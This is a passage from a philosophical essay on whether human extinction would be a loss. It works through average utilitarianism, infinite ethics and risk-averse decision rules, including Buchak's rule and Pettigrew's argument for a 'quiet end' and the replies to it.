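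Suppose Rosa must create either one person who lives now with a welfare of 0 or one who lives later with a welfare of −1. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Rosa creates the person at 0, Ben will ignore them because they will be dead when he chooses, and he will create the one person at 6. That gives Rosa an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben will create the three people at 5 to offset the misery, and the average will be 3.5. Rosa therefore creates the miserable person. She and Ben end up with an outcome they both consider worse than one person at 0 and three at 5, even though they hold the same theory and know all the facts.

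### What the background does to extinction

Tarsney and Thomas also calculate how much an average utilitarian should be willing to sacrifice to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent the human future. They assume ten billion people now with a welfare of 1, a possible future population of 10<sup>17</sup> with a welfare of 2, a background average of 0 and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The table applies their figures to an action that reduces this chance by one in a billion.

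| Theory and background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|
| Averaging, no background | 0.0000002% |
| Averaging, 10<sup>13</sup> background lives | 0.0004% |
| Averaging, 10<sup>20</sup> background lives | 2% |
| Adding, any background | 2% |

The more lives there are elsewhere, the more an average utilitarian should sacrifice for humanity's survival, until the answer matches the total utilitarian's. The scale premise leads us to expect the opposite. If there are no lives elsewhere and the catastrophe happens, the average is just the present generation's welfare, so a sacrifice by that generation lowers it a lot. If there are many lives elsewhere, the present generation is a small part of the average even if the catastrophe happens, so the same sacrifice lowers it much less.

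These figures are based on the assumption that future people would be better off than the background average. If they would be worse off, average utilitarianism implies that their existence makes the world worse, as in the example of the thousand lives at 4. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that if the background consists mainly of small wild animals, most of which die young, its average is probably close to zero or slightly below. Most human lives would then raise it. If the background consists mainly of advanced civilisations, the average could be very high, and even a happy human future might lower it.

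So averaging could support the renewal view after all, if the universe is full of creatures much happier than we are. But it would do so by implying that good human lives are bad for the world, and it has worse implications in the same circumstances. If there are a million background lives at 5, adding a thousand people at 4 lowers the average by about 0.001, while adding a hundred people at −1 lowers it by only 0.0006. An average utilitarian should therefore prefer creating the hundred people, whose lives are worse than nothing, to creating the thousand, whose lives are good. Tarsney and Thomas call a general version of this result Strong Sadistic Addition. It is a good reason not to rely on averaging when averaging implies that missing out on a happy future would be no loss.

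### A small change and a reason to act

Even if humanity's future would change the value of the universe by only a billionth of one per cent, we could still have reason to protect it. Saving one child changes the number of people alive by about one part in eight billion, but nobody thinks this makes it unimportant. To choose well, we have to compare our options with one another, and shrinking every difference between them by the same factor doesn't change which option is best.

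If differences smaller than a fixed share of all the value in the universe didn't count at all, every war and famine would fall below the threshold in a large enough universe. Discovering a few billion inhabited galaxies would then remove our reasons to prevent genocide, even though nothing about the victims had changed.

The size of the universe could still matter when people weigh the good of the world against something else, such as their own comfort. On a variable-value theory, a large background reduces the value of a human future, while my wish for a quiet evening may stay as strong as ever. If I compared the two directly, the quiet evening might win. But a large background reduces the value of saving a stranger's life by the same factor, so I would have to prefer the quiet evening to that as well. It is more plausible that what we owe to others doesn't depend on how many aliens there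 are. (Whether diminishing value should also make us cautious about risks is a separate question.)

### Infinite worlds

All these calculations assume a finite number of lives. The universe may be infinite, as Kant believed. If it is also much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many people, and the argument for indifference looks much stronger.

1. The universe contains an infinite amount of value.
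2. Humanity's future contains a finite amount.
3. Subtracting a finite amount from an infinite one leaves the total unchanged.

Therefore human extinction would not change the total value of the universe.

The situation is no better if the universe contains infinite misery as well as infinite happiness. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so we would have no total to compare.

In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Bostrom points out that if only the total matters and the total is infinite, nothing people do to a finite number of others makes any difference. Neither curing malaria nor fighting a nuclear war would change the total. Anyone who uses this argument to dismiss extinction must therefore say the same about torture, unless they object to torture for some reason other than its effect on the total.

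Most people will conclude that the total is the wrong thing to look at. There are infinitely many whole numbers, and infinitely many remain if we cross out the first million. We can't tell how many we crossed out by counting what remains, but we can by comparing the old list with the new one number by number. Philosophers have tried to compare infinite worlds in a similar way.

Under the simplest rule, one world is better than another if it is better in at least one place and worse in none. Economists call rules of this kind Pareto principles, though they usually compare how people fare instead of places. The rule implies that extinction is a loss if the human future would have been good in every place and nothing elsewhere would change. But a real future would have some bad parts, so we also need a way to weigh better places against worse ones.

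In *Infinite Value and Finitely Additive Value Theory* (1997), Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan offered a rule for comparing worlds that contain the same places. One world is better than another if, whatever finite set of places we start from, we can enlarge it until the first world is ahead by some fixed amount and stays ahead however many more places we add. For extinction, we can start with any finite set and add all the places where the human future would have happened. If that future is good on balance, the world that contains it is ahead by the future's value. Adding more places doesn't change this lead, because the two worlds are the same everywhere else.

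The rule also gives the size of the loss. Although both worlds contain infinite value, the difference between them is finite, so losing a billion good lives is worse than losing a thousand. Parfit's comparison of the two wars therefore still holds in an infinite universe. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that average utilitarians should likewise judge finite changes to an infinite world by the additive theory that average utilitarianism approaches, although it is hard to say what the average welfare of an infinite population is.

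### What the rules cost

The rule just described works well when our choice affects a finite region, but it may give no answer if the effects go on for ever and are sometimes good and sometimes bad. Hayden Wilkinson, in *Infinite Aggregation* (2021), defends a method that considers how value is spread through space and time. Roughly, we add up the value inside a region in each world, expand the region, and check whether one world's total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead.

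This makes the value of a world depend on where people are. Imagine an endless row of planets with one person on each, whose welfare alternates between +1 and −1. The total stays close to zero as we move along the row. Now rearrange the same people so that two happy ones come before each unhappy one, which is possible because there are infinitely many of both. The total now rises by 1 every three planets, so the rearranged world counts as better, although nobody is any happier. The average has also gone from 0 to a third, which shows why the average welfare of an infinite population is hard to define.

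If we then reduce everyone's welfare by 0.1, the pattern becomes +0.9, +0.9, −1.1. The total still increases by 0.7 with every three planets. The method therefore ranks this world above the original one, although everyone is worse off. Wilkinson accepts that we can't always respect both places and people in an infinite world, and he gives priority to places.

In her doctoral thesis, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), Amanda Askell defends the principle that if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in the first while nobody is worse off, the first world is better. She shows that this principle and a few other plausible assumptions imply that many infinite worlds can't be ranked.

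A simplified case shows how this happens. Infinitely many people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world A the even-numbered people are happy and the odd-numbered people are miserable, and in world B it is the other way round. Suppose A is at least as good as B. World C is the same as B except that person 1 is miserable, and world D is the same as A except that person 1 is happy. By the Pareto principle, B is better than C, and D is better than A.

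C is related to D exactly as A is related to B. In each pair, infinitely many people are happy only in the first world, infinitely many are happy only in the second, and there is nobody else. So if A is at least as good as B, C should be at least as good as D. But then A is at least as good as B, B is better than C, C is at least as good as D, and D is better than A, which would make A better than itself. The same reasoning, with A and B exchanged, shows that B cannot be at least as good as A either, so neither world is better and they are not equally good.

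Extinction is also a problem for Askell's principle because it changes who exists. The principle compares worlds that contain the same people, so by itself it can't be used to judge a world without future generations. To count their absence as a loss, we have to compare the worlds place by place instead of person by person, or treat a life that never happens as having zero welfare. Anyone who shares Narveson's view that making happy people is neutral will reject the second option.

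However, the case of A and B involves infinitely many people who gain and infinitely many who lose. If physics limits humanity to a finite part of the universe, our extinction is not like that, and comparing the outcomes place by place still counts it as a loss if our future would have been good. If our survival would benefit infinitely many people and harm infinitely many others, we may be unable to rank it against extinction. But then we would also be unable to rank many other choices with infinite effects, and being unable to rank two worlds is different from knowing that the difference between them is negligible.

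## What risk-averse decision rules recommend

Even people who agree about the value of every possible future have to choose without knowing which one they will get. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought some bets were wrong whatever the odds. In *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that earlier ethics assumed human actions had a narrow reach, and that modern technology has made this assumption false. He later wrote that the "existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action", as quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*.

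Under this rule, it is wrong to accept human extinction in the hope of a successor, however likely the successor is. Jonas thought an individual's right to suicide was debatable, but he denied that humanity has such a right.

However, the rule also protects humanity's "essence". *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004) quotes another version, which requires us to act in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". A billion years of slavery would preserve the species but little that Jonas would call genuine human life. If survival puts humanity's essence at risk and extinction ends its existence, the rule doesn't settle which to choose. Jonas put existence first because without humans nobody would be responsible for anything, but that is a value judgement, and someone who thinks slavery is worse than extinction will not share it.

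### Reasoning from the worst case

The simplest formal version of precaution is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule ignores probabilities, so it is most tempting when nobody knows them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes such situations, in which people can list the possible bad outcomes but can't say how likely each one is.

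Maximin would be absurd as a general rule, since it would forbid crossing the road to collect a fortune. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting John Rawls, proposed using it only under certain conditions:

1. We have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. We care relatively little about what we could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes we can't accept.
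4. The outcomes we consider are realistic.

An artificial virus that might kill everyone and would bring only modest benefits meets these conditions fairly well. Maximin recommends against making it, even if nature might produce a successor, because that possibility does not rule out the worst outcome.

If some futures are worse than extinction, maximin instead recommends a painless and final extinction, because that option has the best worst outcome. Gardiner's second condition blocks this conclusion for most people, because a possible happy future of a billion years is a great deal to give up to avoid the worst futures. His principle then gives no advice. If extinction might also lead to a miserable successor, maximin doesn't favor either option, because the worst outcome is about equally bad whether or not humanity survives.

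*There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the central cases, and doubts that any single rule could capture precaution. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that it is difficult to combine precaution with any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. If even the tiniest increase in the risk of extinction outweighs every ordinary good, we could hardly justify building a laboratory or running an airline. But if an ordinary good can justify a tiny increase, a thousand such goods can justify a thousand increases, which together may amount to a serious risk.

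*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* points out that precaution can rest on either a dislike of unknown odds or a tendency to give worse outcomes extra weight, both described earlier. Buchak's rule develops the second attitude.

### Buchak's rule step by step

In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) introduces the rule with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. At the first she is certain to see 49 new species. At the second she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks these equally likely. The second has the higher expected number, 50, but choosing the first seems perfectly reasonable. Diminishing value can't explain that choice, because Sheila enjoys every new species equally.

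Many people make choices that expected value can't explain. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes the best-known example, from the economist Maurice Allais. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery in which 89 tickets out of 100 pay $1 million, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. They also tend to prefer a lottery in which ten tickets out of 100 pay $5 million to one in which eleven pay $1 million. The two choices differ only in the other 89 tickets, which pay $1 million each in the first choice and nothing in the second. Within each choice, these tickets pay the same whichever option we take, so they should make no difference to someone who maximises expected value.

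Buchak's rule allows both preferences. Suppose $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, and the chooser squares probabilities. The certain million is then worth 1 and the first lottery 0.99. A 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02, and an 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.012.

The same rule can be applied to humanity's future. Suppose, with invented figures, that a miserable future is worth −100, final extinction 0 and a happy future +100, and that if humanity carries on as it is, their probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The expected value is −20 + 0 + 40 = 20. To find the risk-weighted value, we rank the outcomes from worst to best and build up from the bottom:

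1. Start with the value of the worst outcome, −100.
2. The chance of doing at least as well as final extinction is 0.8, and its square is 0.64. Extinction is better than misery by 100, so add 64.
3. The chance of a happy future is 0.4, and its square is 0.16. This is better than extinction by another 100, so add 16.

The total is −100 + 64 + 16 = −20. In effect, the rule has given misery a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.2, and happiness a weight of 0.16 instead of 0.4. In general, for outcomes worth *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and *u*<sub>3</sub>, from worst to best, the risk-weighted value is

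*u*<sub>1</sub> + *r*(*p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub>) × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>) + *r*(*p*<sub>3</sub>) × (*u*<sub>3</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub>),

where *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub> are the probabilities of the two better outcomes and *r* expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. Here *r*(*p*) = *p*², and *r*(*p*) = *p* would give ordinary expected value.

Squaring is not an extreme form of risk aversion. It gives the worse half of the possibilities three times as much weight as the better half, and Mogensen reports that Buchak puts the reasonable limit at about five times.

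Now suppose a project reduces the chance of extinction from 0.4 to 0.3, shifting 0.06 of the probability to happiness and 0.04 to misery. The values change as follows.

| | Misery | Extinction | Happiness | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20 | −20 |
| After | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 22 | −21.1 |

The project is worthwhile for someone who maximises expected value, but not for someone who squares probabilities. They disagree because misery is possible. If the only possible futures were extinction and happiness, cutting the chance of extinction from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise both the expected value, from 60 to 70, and the risk-weighted value, from 36 to 49.

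Critics object that the rule can lead people to choose badly over time. Suppose that on Monday Sheila chooses between a certain 49 species and the gamble. On Tuesday she gets a similar choice with different birds, except that she now sees birds at the risky reserve only if the migration has started. If she takes the certain option both times, she sees 98 species, but the two gambles together would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows on Monday what she will face on Tuesday, she can plan for both days, and under the rule she should then take both gambles. If she doesn't know, he argues, her choices are no more irrational than bets someone makes before and after learning something new.

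### The argument for a quiet end

Pettigrew uses this structure to argue that risk-averse people may do better to hasten extinction than to prevent it. He imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long and happy future, while the Quiet End Foundation works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. The first charity makes a happy future more likely, but also a miserable one, because it may make the future long without making it happy. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), which presents the argument with only three outcomes, gives the example of virologists who make a virus more dangerous to prepare for it. The virus could escape, or someone could use it to hold whole societies to ransom.

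In Pettigrew's model, a long happy future has a probability of one in a million, and a long miserable future, which is as bad as the happy one is good, has a probability of one in a billion. He uses a milder rule than squaring, which raises probabilities to a power of about 1.5. Under this rule, an even chance of seeing 100 new species is worth about as much as seeing 35 for certain. The weight given to the happy future falls from one in a million to one in a billion. The miserable future is the worst outcome, so its weight rises, to about 1.5 in a billion. The miserable future therefore counts for more than the happy one, even though the happy one is a thousand times as likely.

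So the argument depends heavily on the best futures being improbable. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.9 to happiness, 0.09 to extinction and 0.01 to misery should want to prevent extinction even if they square probabilities. A project that moves 0.05 of the probability from extinction to the other outcomes, with 0.049 going to happiness, raises the risk-weighted value from about 79 to 88.

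Another way to resist the conclusion is to change the values. If humanity has final value, as Frick thinks, then the happy and miserable futures are both better than the example assumes. If this adds 10 to each, so that they are worth 110 and −90, cutting the risk of extinction just becomes worthwhile again. Pettigrew doubts that the miserable future should get this extra value. In his view, humans are valuable because of what they could do, such as make art and care for one another, and in that future they never do it. Their cruelty might even make that future worse than its suffering alone would. I think many people who value humanity for its own sake would still reject this, since we don't usually stop valuing people who haven't fulfilled their potential.

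In the published version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), Pettigrew takes no position on what to conclude. He expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject either the theory of value or the assumption that only outcomes matter.

### Whose attitude to risk counts

So far the argument applies only to people who are risk-averse themselves. Pettigrew tries to extend it to everyone with the example of eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader can go on towards the summit and risk a serious fall, or turn back. She can't consult the others, but she knows that five of them would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that when we choose for other people and might harm them, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are fairly risk-averse, and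 if future people are too, even a bold philanthropist should choose cautiously on their behalf.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) offer a simpler explanation of the example: the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if nobody knows the patient's general attitude to risk.

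They also argue that Pettigrew's proposal fails when our choices affect who will exist. Suppose that if you have a child in your twenties, the child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and will grow up to be cautious. If you wait until your thirties, you will have a different child, who is sure to have a satisfactory life and will love taking risks. Whichever child you have, that child's attitude to risk implies that you should have had the other one, because the cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the bold child's favours having a child earlier.

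Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion by considering what it would take to respect other people's attitudes to risk. This seems to require asking how good a gamble is for each person by that person's own standards. But someone who will exist only if the gamble turns out a certain way has no level of welfare in the other outcomes, so the question has no answer for them. We could instead evaluate each person's prospects assuming they exist, combine these evaluations for each possible population, and apply Buchak's rule to the results.

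Mogensen shows that this method can make it bad to add a happy person. His example has three equally likely outcomes, with a total welfare of 4 in the first and 10 in each of the others. In the second outcome, Afryea has 10 and Beom-seok has 0, and in the third it is the other way round. Csaba exists with a welfare of 0 in the first two outcomes and does not exist in the third. Since a different group of people exists in each outcome, the method uses the totals. With squared probabilities, the gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 ≈ 6.67.

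Now suppose that Csaba would also exist in the third outcome, with a welfare of 1. The second and third outcomes then contain the same three people, so the method values each person's prospects across both outcomes together. Afryea's and Beom-seok's prospects are worth 2.5 each and Csaba's are worth 0.25, for a total of 5.25. The whole gamble is then worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 ≈ 4.56. Its value has fallen even though one more person has a good life in the third outcome and nobody else is worse off.

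Mogensen adds that total utilitarians, at whom Pettigrew aims the argument, have no obvious reason to defer to anyone's attitude to risk, because they care only about how good outcomes are. Pettigrew replies that caring about outcomes doesn't settle which attitude to risk to adopt, and that we have to justify this choice to the people it affects. But a duty to justify it to them would not come from the goodness of outcomes. I think these criticisms defeat the attempt to extend the argument to everyone. They don't affect the original argument, which applies to people who are themselves risk-averse.

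### Better ways to avoid a miserable future

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also object to that original argument. They say that even if avoiding misery is the priority, working for extinction may be a poor way to do it. It might be better to work against the things that could make a long future miserable, such as permanent tyranny, war and factory farming.

Suppose, using the earlier figures, that we can reduce the chance of misery from 0.2 to 0.16. If the 0.04 is added to the chance of extinction, the risk-weighted value rises from −20 to about −13.4. If it is added to the chance of happiness, the value rises to about −10.1. Adding it to the chance of happiness is better whatever one's attitude to risk, though it may be harder to achieve.

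In practice, a campaign for extinction might not reduce the chance of misery. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, concedes that his approach would work only if everyone complied and nobody conceived by accident. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh infer that realistic methods would be violent, such as building terrible weapons for a future war, and would make life worse for any survivors. If such a campaign raised the chance of extinction from 0.4 to 0.5 and the chance of misery from 0.2 to 0.22, the risk-weighted value would fall from −20 to about −31.

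A defender could reply that this objection applies only to the available methods, since a painless button that ended humanity would avoid it. But no such button exists, and practical advice has to be limited to what people can do.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case close to the renewal view, in which there is a second planet. There is a 0.3 probability that all civilisations will become dystopias, each worth −100, and a 0.7 probability that all will become utopias, each worth 100. For someone who squares probabilities, letting one planet's civilisation develop is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so an empty planet would be better. Humanity can die out now or wait. If it waits, there is an even chance that it will be able to reach the other planet and prevent civilisation from arising there.

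For such a person, waiting is much worse than dying out now, even though it might prevent a gamble they consider unacceptable. If humanity dies out now, the other planet's gamble goes ahead and is worth −2. If humanity waits, the possible outcomes are a dystopia on the other planet (probability 0.15), two empty planets (0.5) and a utopia on the other planet (0.35). The value of waiting is therefore −100 + 0.7225 × 100 + 0.1225 × 100 = −15.5.

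The ranking of outcomes causes this odd result. The new middle outcome reduces the weight on utopia by three-quarters, from 0.49 to 0.1225, but the weight on dystopia by less than half, from 0.51 to 0.2775. The option value of survival strongly attracts someone who maximises expected value, but it may therefore not persuade someone who follows Buchak's rule. This makes extinction harder to oppose for people who accept the rule, but it is also a reason to doubt the rule, because an ability that we would use only to prevent something we think bad should not make our prospects worse.

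### If extinction may not be final

Pettigrew's risk-averse chooser is attracted to extinction because it rules out terrible futures, even though it also rules out good ones. If nature renews intelligent life, extinction loses this advantage.

Suppose that after human extinction there is a 0.5 chance that nothing follows, a 0.2 chance of a miserable successor and a 0.3 chance of a happy one, and give their futures the same values as ours. The expected value is −20 + 30 = 10, so the chance of renewal makes extinction better. But the risk-weighted value is −100 + 64 + 9 = −27, which is lower than the value of either final extinction (0) or survival (−20).

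As with Tonn's comparison, we should also allow for a successor after a later extinction. The table does this by using the same chances of a successor whenever extinction happens.

| Option | Misery | Nothing | Happiness | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final extinction now | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction now, perhaps with a successor | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 10 | −27 |
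| Survival, with a 0.4 risk of later extinction | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 24 | −21.1 |
| Survival, with that risk cut to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 25 | −20.8 |

Survival is now better than extinction for the risk-averse chooser too. Reducing the risk of extinction is also now slightly worthwhile, although it was harmful when extinction was final. With these figures, the advice changes once the chance of a successor exceeds about 30%, which is within the range of defensible estimates of the chance that intelligent life returns.

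The result about cutting the risk, however, depends on the assumption that a successor would be as likely to end in misery as the human futures the cut would save, with two chances of misery for every three of happiness. If a successor had one chance of misery for every two of happiness, and the chance of a successor were still 0.5, cutting the risk of extinction would again lower the risk-weighted value, from about −17.8 to −18.2. Extinction now would still be worse, at −19.4.

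Even a small chance of a miserable successor matters to someone this cautious. If that chance is 0.02, the chance of a happy successor must be about 0.2 for extinction to be as good as it would be with no successor. If the chance of a miserable successor is 0.2, the chance of a happy one must be 0.6. Renewal strengthens the case for extinction only if a miserable successor is very unlikely. With a 0.3 chance of a happy successor and a 0.7 chance of none, extinction is worth 9, far more than survival. But if humans could create a miserable civilisation, it would be strange to believe that no other intelligent species could.

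Hartmann thought human extinction futile for much the same reason. To get the safety that Pettigrew's chooser wants, people would have to destroy every animal whose descendants might become intelligent, and they would still have no control over other planets. The renewal view therefore weakens the cautious argument for extinction, because someone who is more confident that minds will return should be less confident that extinction would end the danger.

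### When more of a good thing counts for less

Diminishing value can lead to the same advice as Buchak's rule. Suppose the happy future's 100 units count for only 60, while a miserable future still counts for −100. Cutting the risk of extinction from 0.4 to 0.3 then reduces the expected value of humanity's future from 4 to 3.6.

This kind of caution weakens if the universe is large and what diminishes is the value of all the welfare in it. Imagine that total welfare counts for its square root, and compare a certain 100 units with an even chance of 200 or nothing. If there is no other welfare anywhere, the gamble is worth only 50 certain units. If a million units exist elsewhere, it is worth 99.998. The extra units count for less than they would in an empty universe, but the two-hundredth counts for almost as much as the first, so there is little reason to avoid the gamble. (A known background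 makes no difference to Buchak's chooser, because it adds the same amount to every outcome.)

The renewal view is strongest if each additional flourishing civilisation adds less value than the last. At the extreme, someone might care only that at least one civilisation flourishes, and see no value in a second. Suppose that 50 other civilisations exist, and that each has an independent 0.1 chance of flourishing. The chance that they all fail is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.005. If humanity has a 0.4 chance of flourishing, its survival reduces the chance that no civilisation flourishes from about 0.5% to 0.3%, so for this person human extinction would be almost no loss.

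But nobody knows whether these civilisations exist. If we are only 50% confident that they do, the chance that none of them flourishes is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.005, or about 50%. Humanity's survival then reduces the chance that no civilisation flourishes from about 50% to 30%. A person who squares probabilities has even more reason to care about this. If the flourishing of at least one civilisation is worth 100, the risk-weighted value is about 25 without humanity and 49 with it. Assuming more civilisations would barely lower the 50%, because all of them depend on the same uncertain assumption.

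This person must also not care what happens in the civilisations that fail. If each of the 50 has a 0.05 chance of becoming a dystopia, the chance that at least one does is about 92%, so having many civilisations can make a miserable one almost certain as well as a happy one.

### Unknown odds and making no difference

All these calculations use exact probabilities, although nobody has good evidence for them. An ambiguity-averse chooser would instead use a range of probabilities and judge each option by the least favorable ones in that range.

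Suppose that if humanity survives, the chance of extinction is 0.4 and the chance of misery is between 0.1 and 0.3, with happiness making up the rest. The expected value of survival is then between 0 and 40. Suppose also that after extinction there is a 0.5 chance of a successor, but that we know less about what it would be like, so the chance of misery is between 0.1 and 0.4. The expected value of extinction is then between −30 and 30. An ambiguity-averse chooser compares the low ends, 0 and −30, and prefers survival.

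This argument assumes that we know more about humanity than about an unknown species, which is plausible, but not that successors would be worse than us on average. But extinction with no successor would be worth exactly 0 whatever the probabilities were, so ambiguity aversion counts against extinction most clearly when a successor is possible.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares ambiguity aversion with the desire to avoid the worst states of the world and the desire to avoid making no difference. The report applies these attitudes to charities that work on global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes. For catastrophes, it considers a cautious project and a riskier one that has a higher expected value but is more likely to achieve nothing or backfire.

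Using Buchak's rule and assuming effects that last 10,000 to 100,000 years, Rethink Priorities finds these projects between five and a hundred times as cost-effective as the next best option. Pettigrew uses the same kind of rule but reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, because the two analyses count different outcomes as bad. The bad outcomes in Rethink Priorities' model include the loss of humanity's future and the suffering of hens and shrimp, but not a long, miserable human future. Extinction is therefore one of the worst outcomes in the model, so giving bad outcomes extra weight favors preventing it.

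Ambiguity aversion makes the riskier project look much worse, because nobody knows whether it would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, or by how much. A highly ambiguity-averse decision-maker would rank it below doing nothing, but can still find the cautious project worthwhile. Ambiguity aversion discourages gambling on an unknown successor, but it can also discourage uncertain attempts to protect humanity.

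An aversion to making no difference counts more heavily against both projects. Someone with this aversion might prefer a 99% chance of saving 10 people to a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves more people on average, 12 instead of 9.9, but would almost certainly save nobody. Rethink Priorities finds that even a slight aversion of this kind makes the riskier project worse than doing nothing. Someone who would give up the certainty of saving 10 people only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 would not support any of its catastrophe projects.

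This attitude is understandable, but it concerns the donor's part in the outcome as much as the outcome itself. If 100,000 donors each faced the choice above, with independent chances, they would save about 990,000 people if they all took the safer option, and almost certainly about 1.2 million if they all took the riskier one. In *On the Desire to Make a Difference*, Hilary Greaves and colleagues argue that risk aversion about one's own difference can lead a group to results that every benevolent member would regret.

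They also show that it can lead a single person to reject a plainly better prospect for the world. For example, suppose the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and you could change this to 0 for heads and 11 for tails. The world's prospects would improve, because it would still have an even chance of being worth 0 but would otherwise be worth 11 instead of 10. But you would have an even chance of making things worse by 10 or better by 11, so someone averse to doing harm might refuse.

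The prospect of renewal can discourage a donor of this kind. If a successor would have flourished anyway, saving humanity makes less difference, and if the successor would have been better than us, saving humanity does harm. A person who cares about how the world goes also considers these possibilities, but has no reason to give them extra weight just because the donation would then do little good or cause harm.
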